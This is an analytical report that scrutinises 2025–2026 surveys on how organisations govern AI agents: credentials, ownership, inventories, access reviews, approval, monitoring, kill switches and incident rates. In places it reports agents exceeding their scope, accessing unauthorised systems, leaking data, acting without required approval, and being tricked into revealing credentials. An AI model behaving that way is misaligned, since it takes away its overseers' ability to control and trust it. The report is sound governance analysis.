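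About a quarter of the developers in 1Password's survey write credentials for agents directly into scripts or configuration files. Developers handle their own credentials this way too, so the practice is older than agents.

In the Aembit survey, 33% of respondents didn't know how often their organisations rotate (replace) agent credentials. Another 20% reported continuous rotation or a new credential for each use, 17% daily or weekly rotation, 21% monthly or less often, and 9% rarely or never. Among those who did know, 55% reported rotation at least weekly and 13% rarely or never. This is a better result than the 33% alone would suggest if the respondents who didn't know work at similar organisations, but they may well work at ones that rotate credentials less often.

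Even if its credentials are rotated frequently, an agent can keep its access until a person or an automated process revokes it. In 1Password's survey, 40% of developers give agents persistent access to systems and secrets. Help Net Security reports that 42% of the IT and security leaders in Delinea's survey had no automatic way to remove AI access at the end of a session. Some of those organisations revoke access on a schedule or at the next audit, and others rely on employees to disconnect the tool.

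*AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a quarter of companies run agents on APIs, and four in ten haven't worked out how those agents log in. If both figures are shares of all companies, at least 15% haven't settled how agents will log in but don't run them yet, so they could still give each agent its own identity from the start.

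## What surveys say about ownership, inventory and review

After creating a separate identity for an agent, an organization still has to make a person or team responsible for it, add it to an inventory, review its permissions periodically and remove it when the work ends. Surveys cover all of these stages, but they often group agents with older software.

Agents and their credentials need separate rules. As THE Journal's *Report Recommends Separate Governance Model for 'Non-Human Identities'* (2026) explains, the identity is the agent or program itself, and a key or token is only something it uses to log in. Ownership rules apply to the identity, and rotation and renewal rules apply to the credential. A company could replace an agent's key every night without knowing who is responsible for the agent.

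### Creation policies

In the Oasis survey, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 78% of organisations don't have documented and formally adopted policies for creating or removing AI identities. The subheading of its press release shortens this to "lack policies for creating AI identities", which is a stronger claim, because the 78% would include organisations that have only a draft policy or a checklist that every engineer follows.

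The Zenity survey gives a rough idea of how large that group might be. In it, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 50% of organisations had at least partly documented policies on agent use, but only 31% had formally adopted one. If the 50% includes the 31%, about 19% had at least a partly written policy that they hadn't formally adopted.

The Oasis question also covers both creation and removal, which organisations seem to handle very differently. In the Token Security survey, 52% had a defined process for creating or onboarding agents, but only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning them (Simko, 2026, *Autonomous, But Not Controlled*). If Oasis's respondents answered yes only when their policies covered both, that would explain why just 22% did. Most of them also counted service accounts and API keys as AI identities, so the 78% figure doesn't describe agents alone.

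Among Oasis's respondents, 14% create and remove these identities fully automatically, 41% partly automatically and 27% entirely by hand. The press release doesn't account for the other 18%. Full automation isn't necessarily safer, because a script can quickly create a thousand accounts with no owner or expiry date if it isn't written to assign them. More than 16% of organisations don't track when new AI-related identities appear, so they can easily fail to name an owner at that point.

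### Who is the owner?

An agent's owner is responsible for reviewing it, approving changes to it, responding when something goes wrong, and removing it. Without an owner, investigators may not know whether an agent is misbehaving or doing exactly what someone configured it to do, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026). In the invented shop, the log lists the address change under the support employee's name, but investigators would need to ask whoever wrote the agent's instructions.

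In the Zenity survey, reported in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), 15% of organisations said that 76–100% of their agents have a defined owner. The most common answer, given by 34% of organisations, was 26–50%. The summary doesn't break down the other 51%. If the question offered four bands and every organisation chose one, each of the two remaining bands holds between 17% and 34% of organisations, because neither can exceed the most common answer.

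| Share of agents with an owner | Organisations | Lowest case | Highest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76–100% | 15% | 15% of organisations, at 76% | 15% of organisations, at 100% |
| 51–75% | 17% to 34% | 17%, at 51% | 34%, at 75% |
| 26–50% | 34% | 34%, at 26% | 34%, at 50% |
| 0–25% | 17% to 34% | 34%, at 0% | 17%, at 25% |
| Average across organisations | | 29% | 62% |

Under these assumptions, the average organisation has owners for between 29% and 62% of its agents. Any "don't know" answers would widen the range. Like Gravitee's figure for unmonitored agents, this is an average of organisations' percentages. If a few companies run thousands of agents, the share of all agents with an owner could fall outside the range.

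*Enterprise AI Security Starts With AI Agents*, Zenity's page about the survey it sponsored, says that only 15% "have defined ownership for most agents". That figure leaves out organisations in the 51–75% band, which should count because "most" means more than half. With four bands, the correct figure is between 32% and 49%, at least twice as high.

The press release also switches between "defined ownership" and "ownership visibility", which are different things. An agent that the marketing team built may have a clear owner whom the security team has never heard of. The respondents worked in IT and security, so some of the agents they counted as ownerless probably do have an owner. But if one of those agents starts deleting files overnight, the staff on duty may still not know whom to call.

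Aembit asked respondents which team mainly decides how agents log in and what they can access. Security was the most common answer at 28%, followed by development or engineering at 21%, IT at 19% and identity teams at 9%. Only 9% reported "no clear owner", but this doesn't contradict Zenity's result, because Zenity asked what share of agents had a named owner. For example, a company with 100 agents might let its security team decide what each may access but have named an owner for only 40. It would correctly be counted in both Aembit's 28% and Zenity's 26–50% band.

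In the Aembit survey, 77% of respondents named a team that owns agent access. This contradicts the headline of Help Net Security's article on the survey, which claims that "nobody knows" who owns it at most companies. Respondents at different companies named different teams, but that doesn't mean ownership is unclear within any one company.

Baron also asked who is responsible when an agent does something unintended. Security or IT teams were named by 28%, development or engineering by 25%, and business or product owners by 18%. Another 9% said several teams share the responsibility, 6% named the user who started the agent, and 15% were unsure. This question is closer to ownership in the sense of being accountable for an agent, but the answers describe an organisation's usual practice, not the number of agents.

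Other surveys also asked about teams. Strata Identity's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents starts with identity governance* (2026) lists security at 39%, IT at 32% and AI functions at 13%. It presents the spread as evidence of "accountability gaps", but this evidence is weak for the same reason. Omada's *The State of Identity Governance 2026* (2026), from another identity company, covers 577 identity and security leaders at US enterprises. They most often named security teams as responsible for non-human identities, and only a small percentage reported no clearly defined owner. Even so, an agent can easily lack an owner when every respondent at the company can name the responsible department.

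The Oasis survey has a much higher figure. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 51% of respondents named a lack of clear ownership or accountability among their most significant "pain points", and that 51% named excessive permissions. These add up to more than 100%, so respondents must have been able to choose more than one answer, and anywhere from 2% to 51% of them could have chosen both. The percentages measure how many respondents considered each problem among their most significant, not how many organisations have ownerless agents with too much access, let alone how many agents fit that description. A company with three ownerless accounts out of a thousand might well have named ownership if those three had caused trouble.

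### Lists and tracing

In the Strata survey, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 21% of organisations keep a real-time registry or inventory of their agents. The other 79% presumably include some that update a list periodically and some that have no list. According to the press release, most organisations can see some agents some of the time, but rarely in one place.

Security chiefs gave a more positive picture when asked about confidence instead of lists. In Okta's survey of this group, 47% felt confident that they could identify all the agents in their environment, although fewer than 30% strongly agreed. In Okta's March 2026 survey of executives and office workers, 90% of the executives were confident in their organisation's visibility into AI tools. The gap may be large partly because identifying all agents is a demanding standard. Security chiefs may also know better than chief executives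 what they are missing.

In the Strata survey, 28% of organisations could reliably trace an agent's actions "to a human or system across all environments", according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Strata Identity instead writes "human sponsor" on its own page. The share of organisations that can always trace an action to a person could be well below 28%, because the Cloud Security Alliance's wording also covers traces that end at a system, such as a service account shared by five programs.

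In the Aembit survey, 25% of respondents strongly agreed that they could trace an agent's actions, close to Strata's 28%. Perhaps a quarter of organisations can reliably trace these actions, though the trail may not always lead to a person.

To trace an action to a sponsor, an organisation usually finds the identity that acted in a log, then looks up the person linked to that identity in a registry. If the same respondents answered both of Strata's questions, at least 7% of organisations trace actions everywhere without a real-time registry. They may use a list that they update less often, which would work for older agents but could omit one created the day before.

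### Unknown agents

In the Token Security survey, 82% of respondents reported discovering previously unknown AI agents in the past year, and 41% reported that this had happened more than once. In the headline of its press release on the survey, the Cloud Security Alliance claims that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents in their environments". The survey result doesn't show this, because an agent is no longer unknown once a company has discovered it, and the company may have registered it or shut it down the same week.

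Suppose two companies each have ten unknown agents. One searches its systems and finds eight, while the other doesn't look. The company that searched would be among the 82% that discovered unknown agents, although it has only two left to find, and the other would be among the 18% that discovered none, with all ten still unknown.

The 82% is a reasonable minimum for the share of respondents' organisations that had an unknown agent at some point in the year, because an organisation must have had one to discover it. It doesn't measure how many unknown agents remain. Simko describes the discoveries as agents or "autonomous workflows", so some may have been little more than scripts that move files overnight.

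*The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) treats discoveries of unknown agents as a challenge to the 68% who expressed high confidence in their visibility. If everyone answered both questions, at least half of the organisations were highly confident and had found an unknown agent. These answers can be consistent, because a team that searches regularly has better grounds for confidence than one that has never looked. The article also distinguishes between knowing enough about agents for daily operations and knowing about all of them, and finding one unknown agent disproves only the second.

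The discoveries are more useful as a guide to where to search. Respondents most often found unknown agents in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language model platforms, including custom assistants and plugins (47%). Next were software with built-in automation (40%) and developer-created workflows (40%). Companies also run their approved agents in these places, so a security team can't find the unapproved ones just by looking for unfamiliar software.

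In the Zenity survey, 54% of organisations reported having between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents, meaning agents that nobody approved. Security teams must know of these agents to count them, and may know all about them. The range is so wide that it includes both a company with one unapproved meeting assistant and a company with 100 unapproved agents in its customer database. The remaining 46% could include organisations with more than 100.

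Okta's survey of office workers helps explain how agents end up outside official lists. It found that 52% had used an AI tool at work without approval, and 24% did so regularly. The most common reasons were that their own accounts were easier to use (80%) and that their team already used the tool (78%), while 57% found the approval process too slow or difficult. Only 6% didn't know they needed approval, so policy reminders probably won't help much.

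These tools include chatbots, so 52% isn't the share of workers with an unknown agent. The rate ranged from 31% in France to 67% in the US. A survey's count of unknown agents may therefore depend partly on where its respondents work, and the Cloud Security Alliance's press releases give respondents' locations only as "various".

### Access reviews

In an access review, someone checks whether an identity still needs its permissions. The largest survey with a figure on this is *The State of Identity Security 2026* (2026), commissioned by the security company Sophos, which covered 5,000 IT and cybersecurity leaders in 17 countries. It found that only 34% of organisations "regularly" rotate or audit service accounts and other non-human identities.

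Sophos defines "regularly" as at least once a week. In the full results, 11% do it continually, 23% weekly, 38% quarterly, 20% every six months and 8% yearly or less often. About 72% do it at least once a quarter, which is much less alarming than the 34% who do it at least weekly. The magazine Security Management repeated the 34% without mentioning the weekly threshold, though it listed the quarterly figure further down.

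A bigger problem is that Sophos asked about rotating and auditing in a single question, so a company that changes its keys every week but has never reviewed a permission would count towards the 34%. Sophos also groups AI agents with service accounts, API keys and connected devices such as cameras. The 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, also combines AI agents with other software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs*, 74% of organisations in the survey use "AI agents or automations" that require credentials, which could include backup scripts that don't use AI.

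The Token Security survey did include questions about agents, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that 68% of organisations review agents' permissions. But its summary doesn't specify how often, or how many of their agents the reviews cover. None of these surveys shows how often organisations review agents' permissions separately from those of older service accounts.

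Existing reviews may also miss agents. Help Net Security's article on the Oasis survey, *AI is flooding IAM systems with new identities*, describes teams that handle AI-related identities as exceptions, outside the usual review cycle, but gives no figure for how common this is. In the Aembit survey, 22% of respondents said their organisation applies its access control framework to agents very consistently, 32% said mostly consistently and 14% said not at all.

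Okta found that 34% of organisations always apply the same security controls to agents and other automated systems as to people. On the same page, it claims that nearly two-thirds apply weaker controls to agents. That doesn't follow, because the other 66% includes any organisation that usually but not always applies the same controls, or that applies stricter ones to agents.

Most organisations don't spend much time on reviews. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* (2026), which also draws on the Oasis survey, found that 29% of organisations spend more than 24 hours a month managing, auditing and reviewing non-human identities. A company that spent 24 hours checking 2,000 such identities would have about 43 seconds for each. That might be enough time to confirm that an account exists, but hardly enough to work out which of its permissions an agent needs.

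Many organisations seem to know their checks are weak. In the Strata survey, 84% of respondents doubted they could pass a compliance audit of agents' behaviour or access controls. These answers are only opinions, but respondents had little reason to make their employers look bad, so their doubts deserve more weight than the confident answers.

### Retired agents and their keys

Survey figures are lowest for the removal stage. In the Token Security survey, 59% of organisations clearly documented what their agents were for, but only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning them. Only 19% were highly confident that they fully retire their agents, which suggests that organisations don't have much trust in informal arrangements either. Such arrangements might still work at a small company if the engineer who built an agent reliably deletes it afterwards.

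Switching an agent off doesn't cancel its credentials. Suppose a company ends a trial of an agent that checks invoices, and an engineer deletes the agent's software. The accounting system still has the agent's account, its permissions and a record of its static key. Copies of the key remain in a configuration file and on the engineer's old laptop. Anyone who finds a copy can log in, because the accounting system doesn't check whether the agent exists.

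To close this route, someone has to revoke the key and preferably delete the account. A short-lived token would have expired on its own, but if the agent also held a long-lived credential for requesting new tokens, someone would still have to revoke that credential.

Shared accounts make access harder to revoke. If four other programs use the same account, the company can't delete it, and changing the key will break those programs until someone updates them. Help Net Security reports that security teams may spend hours or days finding out where a token is used, who owns it and which systems depend on it. The token keeps working in the meantime.

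Staff turnover adds to the backlog. When an employee leaves, the company normally closes their account, and any agent that worked through it loses that access. An agent with its own identity keeps its access but loses its owner. Simko describes an agent that seems low-risk in January but may still have access to a live database in December, after its creator has left or everyone has forgotten it. If 15% of staff leave each year and nobody takes over their agents, roughly 15% of agents will lose their owner in the first year.

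Managers may not notice orphaned or unused accounts. In Omada's survey, 74% of organisations regularly report to senior leaders on how promptly they grant and remove access, but fewer report how many accounts are orphaned or unused. Those figures cover people's accounts as well as software accounts. Reported removal times can also look good if they include only the accounts that someone remembered to remove.

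Organisations can be slow to revoke credentials even in an emergency. In the Oasis survey, 24% take more than 24 hours to rotate or revoke a credential after a possible exposure, and 30% take more than a day to assess a serious leak. A retired agent's key may never trigger an alert, so it could easily stay valid for much longer. The surveys don't measure how long, but logs can show a credential's age and when it was last used.

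The problem is older than AI agents. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *State of Non-Human Identity Security Survey Report*, an earlier survey about software accounts in general, only 20% of organisations had formal processes for offboarding and revoking API keys, almost the same as the 21% with a formal process for retiring agents. In its summary of the Oasis survey, the Alliance argues that AI magnifies existing weaknesses in managing these identities rather than creating an entirely new kind of problem.

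Agents probably make the problem worse, because many begin as short trials and people outside IT can set them up in minutes. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends that every token for an AI system have an owning team and an expiry date, and that the team justify each renewal. Under that rule, a forgotten agent's token would eventually stop working.

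## What surveys say about monitoring, human approval and stopping an agent

While an agent is running, a person can approve its actions, software can block some of them, staff can monitor what it does, and an administrator can stop it. Surveys have covered all four, usually with one question each.

### How much organisations let agents do alone

In the Token Security survey, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 53% of organisations let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and have a person review riskier actions. Another 24% keep a person involved in most tasks, and 13% run fully autonomous agents. The press release doesn't account for the other 10%.

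So at least 66% let agents do some work alone. The real share is probably closer to 90%, because a person involved in "most tasks" isn't involved in the rest.

The most common answer covers very different arrangements, since each organisation decides for itself what is low-risk. The invented shop would probably have classed editing a customer record as low-risk, yet one such edit sent a parcel to the wrong house. "Review" is also vague, since it can include a manager reading a list of refunds the day after the money was paid out.

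The survey also asked what happens when an agent exceeds its scope. 38% of organisations require approval, 11% block the action automatically, and 24% only require a log entry. The 49% that require approval or block the action therefore have a control that could stop it. The press release leaves out the other 27% of answers, which might include alerts, "don't know" or no response at all.

All of these answers depend on the organisation noticing when an agent leaves its scope. If the agent lacks permission for an action, the system refuses the request without any further rule. An action that the permissions allow but the operators never intended is harder to catch, because software must compare it with some description of the job. Two-thirds of respondents said they had clear guardrails, but a guardrail could be one sentence in the agent's instructions, which the model may misread.

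### Safeguards that prevent and safeguards that record

The Aembit survey asked which safeguards organisations apply to sensitive or high-impact actions. Baron reports the shares below. They add up to 183% because respondents could choose more than one safeguard.

| Safeguard | Share | When it works | Can it prevent an action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy-based restrictions | 59% | Before the action | Yes, if software enforces the policy |
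| Human approval or review | 53% | Before or after | Yes, if the agent has to wait |
| Logging and monitoring after the action only | 39% | After | No, though it may help to prevent the next one |
| Runtime checks or validations | 32% | While the agent works | Yes, if a failed check blocks the action |

In the shop, a policy restriction could have barred the agent from changing delivery addresses. A runtime check could have allowed other address changes but refused this one because the customer hadn't asked for it. An approval step would have shown the employee the new address, and she might have noticed the mistake. The log recorded the change correctly but didn't prevent the parcel from going to the customer's sister.

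The Cloud Security Alliance argues that restrictions set in advance suit agents poorly, because agents choose their steps as they go. It claims that without enforcement at runtime, nothing stops an action that fits the agent's permissions but violates the intent. That claim is too strong, because an employee who reads an approval request can stop such an action. It does hold when restrictions set in advance are the only control. The shop can bar exports in advance because no reply will ever need one, but it can't list every wrong address.

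The share of organisations relying on logs alone could be anything up to 39%, because some respondents probably chose the answer containing "only" even though they also have other safeguards. If all 39% had no other safeguard, nearly all the remaining 61% would need to have policy restrictions, which is possible but less likely.

Estimates of automatic blocking differ even more. Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), the full report on its telephone interviews, found that only 3% of organisations used automated prevention to govern AI. Another 22% had only informal guidelines and 21% had no governance controls. In Token Security's survey, 11% automatically blocked an agent that exceeded its scope. Up to 59% of Aembit's respondents may have automatic restrictions, depending on what they meant by a policy. Ordinary access systems refuse requests that lack permission, so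 more than 3% of organisations in Teleport's survey must have some automatic barrier. Its respondents may have chosen the one description that best fitted their AI governance as a whole.

### What a yes to "human approval" leaves open

In the Strata survey, 68% of respondents rated human oversight of agents essential or very important. Respondents who select "human approval" in a survey may mean approval of one payment step or of every message an agent sends, but Strata also reports which actions respondents thought should wait for a person: access to sensitive data (69%), changes to systems (68%) and financial transactions (62%).

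Those figures describe what organisations say they require, so the 69% is not a measure of observed practice. Strata argues that organisations lack the means to insert approvals at the right moments, though it sells such controls and has a commercial interest in saying so. The 38% that did not report requiring approval for financial transactions are not necessarily careless, since some may not let agents handle money at all.

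A rule can also exist without anything enforcing it. If a handbook tells staff to approve deletions but the agent's account can delete records without approval, a respondent can still truthfully answer yes to a survey question about approval. Even a software setting may fail to enforce the rule. Michael and Roesner found that a chatbot created a draft without the approval that was supposedly required.

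Someone also has to read the requests. An employee who receives 200 a day and spends 30 seconds on each needs 100 minutes, and in a busy week will probably approve some without reading them carefully. Teleport notes that reviewers are used to colleagues who hedge or ask questions when they are unsure, but an AI system proposes a bad configuration as confidently as a good one. An approver who relies on tone to decide which requests to check closely will therefore miss some of the worst. "Confidently wrong" configurations were the most common worry among Teleport's respondents, at 59%.

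The Cloud Security Alliance points out that a security team can't decide when an agent needs approval if it doesn't know the agent exists. In that survey, 82% of respondents had discovered unknown agents within a year, so many of the organisations that reported human review probably had agents that it didn't cover at some point.

Survey answers like these may not hold up under follow-up questions. In Token Security's *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026), the company's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, described security leaders who first say they can see their agents, then change their answer as the conversation goes deeper. They may know about their company's official agents but miss coding agents on laptops and automations that employees built. This is a vendor's anecdote about visibility, so it's weak evidence on approval, but a survey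 with one tick-box would record only the first answer.

A proper check would examine the settings and logs of organisations that answered yes. It would measure how many sensitive actions were approved beforehand, how long approvers took and how often they refused. Records of tool use can supply part of this data.

### AI changes to infrastructure

Teleport came closer to asking about events. It asked how often AI systems change infrastructure (the servers, networks and settings that a company's software runs on) without human oversight. Of those surveyed, 43% said at least monthly, 12% said never and 7% didn't know. If the remaining 38% said less often than monthly, about four in five organisations have had such a change.

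The 43% is about 88 of the 205 respondents. "At least monthly" is a minimum, so it covers anything from one change a month to one a minute. Teleport's chart adds "weekly to constantly" in brackets, so many of the 88 may have meant far more often than once a month.

The effect of a change matters more than the number of changes. Adding a spare server during a busy hour and opening a customer database to the public internet each count as one change. The server costs a little money and the system can remove it later, but exposing the database could hurt the company for years.

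It's also unclear what respondents took "without human oversight" to mean. For example, an engineer might approve a rule that adds servers whenever demand passes a certain level, and software might then apply it a hundred times without anyone approving each change. As with Teleport's other results, the AI may not have been an agent. The 43% is decent evidence that unreviewed changes are routine at many companies, but we can't infer much from it about how much damage agents could do there.

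### What counts as monitoring

Monitoring affects how long a problem lasts. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that in the Token Security survey, 59% of organisations monitor agents periodically and only 16% monitor them continuously in real time. These figures do not account for the remaining quarter of respondents.

If an engineer checks an agent's log every Monday morning, a mistake made at a random moment goes unseen for three and a half days on average. The Zenity survey suggests such delays are realistic, because the Cloud Security Alliance reports that detecting and responding to agent incidents takes hours and even days. Only 16% of respondents were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents, and 44% had low or no confidence.

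Strata makes the much stronger claim that nearly 80% of organisations can't tell in real time what their autonomous AI is doing or who is responsible for it. This seems to be based on the 79% that lack a real-time registry of agents. But a registry is only a list of agents. A company could monitor every tool call live while updating its list once a month, or keep a perfect list without monitoring what the agents do.

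### Gravitee's 1.5 million unmonitored agents

The best-known figure on monitoring is Gravitee's estimate that large US and UK firms have 1.5 million unmonitored agents, which was extrapolated from a survey rather than counted. As CSO Online describes, Gravitee multiplied a mean of 36.9 agents per firm by 85,250 firms to get a total of about 3.15 million agents. The 1.5 million is 47% of that total. The estimate assumes that the surveyed firms are representative, that their executives are well informed, that respondents mean the same thing by "agent", and that firms with many agents monitor the same share of them as firms with few.

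The 750 respondents together reported about 27,700 agents (750 × 36.9). Each reported agent represents about 114 in the final total, so an error of one agent in the answers changes that total by about 114.

The split of responses between the two countries could also affect the estimated total. A third of the answers came from the UK, which has about a tenth of the firms. If UK firms averaged 50 agents and US firms about 30, the overall mean would still be 36.9, but the total would fall to roughly 2.7 million. Gravitee may have adjusted for this, though CSO Online doesn't mention it in its account.

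A bigger difficulty is that sources describe the 47% differently. Gravitee calls these agents "not actively monitored and not secured", which means they lack both. IT Brief UK's *Half of corporate AI agents running without oversight* (2026) uses "not actively monitored or secured". CSO Online refers to agents that are not "actively monitored and secured", which could include agents that lack only one. If three of ten agents lack only monitoring, two lack only security and two lack both, the count is two when it covers only agents that lack both, and seven when it covers agents that lack either. A company that checks its logs every Monday could also reasonably answer either way when asked whether it "actively" monitors its agents.

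The industry averages suggest that some respondents were guessing. A Gravitee release reposted by RCN America Colorado (2026) puts the average share of agents monitored at 47.21% in financial services, 46% in travel, and half in manufacturing and telecommunications. Banks face much stricter rules than most manufacturers, so one would expect them to monitor a noticeably larger share of their agents. People who don't know a percentage often pick something near the middle. That habit would produce averages near 50% in every industry, and it would make the 47.21% figure less precise than its two decimal places imply.

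Gravitee rounds up when it claims "more than 1.5 million" ungoverned agents, since 47% of 3.15 million is about 1.48 million. The underlying survey does support the weaker claim that many technology executives think a large part of their firm's agents lacks proper monitoring or security, which doesn't depend on a national total.

Gravitee changed the question in its next survey. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Millions of AI agents are running unsupervised, survey warns* that about 2.4 million of the 7.2 million agents in the new estimate (34%) were fully autonomous, meaning they could decide and act without approval.

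The increase from 1.5 million to 2.4 million doesn't show growth in unmonitored agents, because whether an agent needs human approval doesn't determine whether it is monitored. Gravitee's chief executive ignores automatic blocks and narrow permissions in claiming that "nothing" stands between these agents and chaos. The 34% doesn't contradict the 13% in Token Security's survey, because Gravitee counted agents and the Cloud Security Alliance counted organisations.

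### Cutting off an agent

In the Aembit survey, 29% of respondents were very confident that they could rapidly revoke a misbehaving agent's access, 35% were moderately confident, 20% were slightly confident, 10% weren't confident and 6% were unsure. Baron doesn't define "rapidly". In the Oasis survey, about a quarter of organisations took more than a day to replace or revoke an exposed credential, a delay that could let a misbehaving agent keep deleting files.

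The survey also asked how organisations would limit a misbehaving agent's access, and again they could choose several methods.

| Method | Share | What it stops | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the identity | 49% | New logins by anything that uses the identity | Open sessions, in systems that check only at login |
| Revoke active session tokens | 49% | The current sessions | A key that lets the agent log in again |
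| Shut down the computing environment | 42% | The agent's program | Its credentials and permissions |
| Block activity through workflow automation | 37% | Actions that pass through the workflow | Any direct route around it |
| Change access policies in real time | 33% | The chosen actions | The rest of its access |
| Manual review and intervention only | 21% | Depends on the person | Everything, until someone acts |
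| No clear mechanism | 7% | Nothing reliably | Everything |

A thorough response combines several of these measures. An administrator who only revokes the session may find the agent logged in again a second later, and one who only shuts down the program leaves its permissions in place for the next restart. Baron calls shutting down the environment blunt for that reason. Changing the access policy is more precise, since the shop could remove the export right and let the agent keep drafting replies.

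The 49% who disable the agent's identity will find this much easier if the agent has its own. If it shares a service account with the programs that take payments and print delivery labels, disabling the account stops all three, so the engineer on duty has to choose between leaving a misbehaving agent running and stopping sales. If the agent runs under an employee's account, disabling that account locks the employee out too.

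Revoking only the agent's token avoids this, but not if all three programs log in with the same static key. The engineer then has to find and shut down the agent's software. If she can't find it, perhaps because a former colleague set it up, she has to disable the account after all.

When Aembit asked respondents what would most help them to use more agents safely, 52% chose real-time visibility into agents' actions, 45% chose a clear separation between agents' identities and people's, and only 24% chose an immediate kill switch. Some may already have a kill switch, or think they do. But the preference for visibility and separate identities is sensible, because an engineer can't switch off an agent until she has noticed the problem and worked out which account it uses.

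## How many organisations report unintended actions and incidents

In seven surveys from 2025 and 2026, the share of organisations that have had trouble with their AI agents ranges from 18% to 88%. Most of the published summaries paraphrase the questionnaire, so the table describes what each figure counts only as closely as those summaries allow.

| Survey | What respondents reported | Period | Share |
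|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitee | A confirmed or suspected security or data privacy incident related to an agent | 12 months | 88% |
| SailPoint | Agents took an unintended action | Not stated | 80% |
| SailPoint | Agents accessed unauthorised systems or resources | Not stated | 39% |
| Token Security | A security incident involving an agent or autonomous workflow | 12 months | 65% |
| Cequence | An agent acted outside its intended scope | Not stated | 65% |
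| Teleport | A confirmed (35%) or suspected (24%) incident related to AI in infrastructure | Not stated | 59% |
| Zenity | Agents exceed their intended permissions "occasionally or sometimes" | Not stated | 53% |
| Zenity | A security incident involving an agent | 12 months | 47% |
| VentureBeat | A near-miss with an agent, caught before harm | 12 months | 36% |
| VentureBeat | A confirmed agent security incident | 12 months | 18% |

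Gravitee's 88% counts both confirmed and suspected incidents, while VentureBeat's 18% counts only confirmed ones. The examples in Gravitee's release include agents that acted on outdated information, which many security teams wouldn't log as a security incident. In VentureBeat's survey, near-misses were twice as common as confirmed incidents, and another 42% of respondents had neither.

SailPoint used the loosest standard, under which an unintended action could be as small as a message to the wrong colleague. Some of the reported actions are serious, though. 39% of respondents said their agents had accessed unauthorised systems, 33% said they had shared sensitive or inappropriate data, and 32% said they had downloaded sensitive content. "Unauthorised" is ambiguous here, and many of these respondents probably meant that nobody had wanted the agent in those systems, rather than that it lacked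 permission. SailPoint also found that at 23% of companies someone had tricked an agent into revealing access credentials. This finding deserves more attention than the 80% figure, because anyone who gets a working credential can use it without the agent.

### All organisations, or only those with agents?

SailPoint reports the 80% as a share of "companies" and says that 82% of organisations use agents, but its release doesn't specify whether the 80% includes companies without agents. If it is a share of all 353 respondents, then 98% of the companies with agents had seen an unintended action (80 ÷ 82). If it is a share of only the companies with agents, then 66% of all respondents had seen one (0.80 × 82%). The second reading seems more likely, because it would be odd to ask a company without agents what its agents had done.

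Gravitee's figure has a similar problem. If 88% of its firms had an incident with an agent, at least 88% must have had agents. In the Aembit survey a month later, 82% of respondents said their organisation used agents. Gravitee therefore either left out firms without agents or surveyed a group unusually keen on them.

VentureBeat's shares are percentages of all respondents, including the roughly 4% who run no agents in production or don't track incidents. Excluding them would raise the combined share for incidents and near-misses only slightly, from 54% to about 56%.

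Teleport's 59% cannot be converted into a rate for agents. Teleport's definition of AI in infrastructure also included compliance automation, incident detection and ChatOps (running technical work from a chat window), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*.

### Why chance can't explain the gap

The Token Security and Zenity surveys are the fairest pair to compare, because the Cloud Security Alliance ran both and each asked about agent incidents in the past year. Yet 65% of organisations reported an incident in the Token Security survey, compared with 47% in the Zenity survey.

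The 18-point gap between these two surveys has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 418 + 0.47 × 0.53 ÷ 445), or 3.3 percentage points. The gap is therefore about 5.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that wide less than once in ten million pairs of surveys.

Different denominators could explain a small part of the gap between the Zenity and Token Security figures, if only the Zenity figure includes organisations without agents. In the Zenity survey, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 5% of organisations use one agent platform, 44% use two or three, and 43% use four or more. Those shares add up to 92%, so if everyone answered, at most 8% had no platform. Excluding that 8% would raise the Zenity incident rate from 47% to 51%, still 14 points below the Token Security rate.

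The timing of the surveys probably doesn't explain all of the gap between Zenity's 47% and Token Security's 65%. Zenity's fieldwork took place in September and November 2025 and Token Security's in January 2026. For the rate to rise that much in roughly three months, a third of the organisations without an incident (18 of every 53) would need to have had their first in that time. At a steady pace that produces 47% in a year, only about 15% of them would. Dates don't explain the wider spread either. VentureBeat's survey is the newest in the table, and its 54% is far below the 88% that Gravitee found six months earlier.

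Differences in wording probably explain more. The Token Security survey counted incidents involving either an agent or an "autonomous workflow", which may be just a script, while the Zenity summaries mention only agents.

Recruitment alone could explain the whole gap. If the true rate were 47% and people with an incident were about twice as likely to complete the survey, the result would be 65%. A factor of two is plausible, since people who have had an incident with an agent are surely more interested in a questionnaire about such incidents. But the Cloud Security Alliance describes both groups of respondents in the same words, so its summaries don't show that recruitment differed.

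Surveys with similar totals can also differ widely in their rates of confirmed incidents. Teleport's total is 59% and VentureBeat's is 54%, a difference that chance could easily explain. But Pitts gives a confirmed rate of 35% for Teleport, nearly double VentureBeat's 18%, and that gap is more than three standard errors. The rest of Teleport's total is suspected incidents, while the rest of VentureBeat's is near-misses. Gravitee's release doesn't separate confirmed from suspected incidents in its 88%, but if the proportions were the same as Teleport's, about 52% of its respondents would have had a confirmed incident.

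The most cautious reading of these surveys is that 18% to 35% of organisations report a confirmed incident, though the upper figure covers all AI, not just agents. Figures above 50% almost certainly include suspected incidents or near-misses, or rely on a broad definition of an incident.

### How often agents exceed their scope

In one of the Cloud Security Alliance's examples of a scope violation, a procurement agent is supposed only to suggest vendors, but it emails a supplier for a quote. The company may well have given the agent permission to send email.

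Zenity (2026) says respondents were asked how often agents exceed their intended permissions. The published summaries report only that 53% chose "occasionally or sometimes" and 8% chose "never". The other 39% could have answered "rarely", "often" or "don't know", depending on the options offered. The share of respondents whose agents exceed their permissions depends heavily on how that 39% answered.

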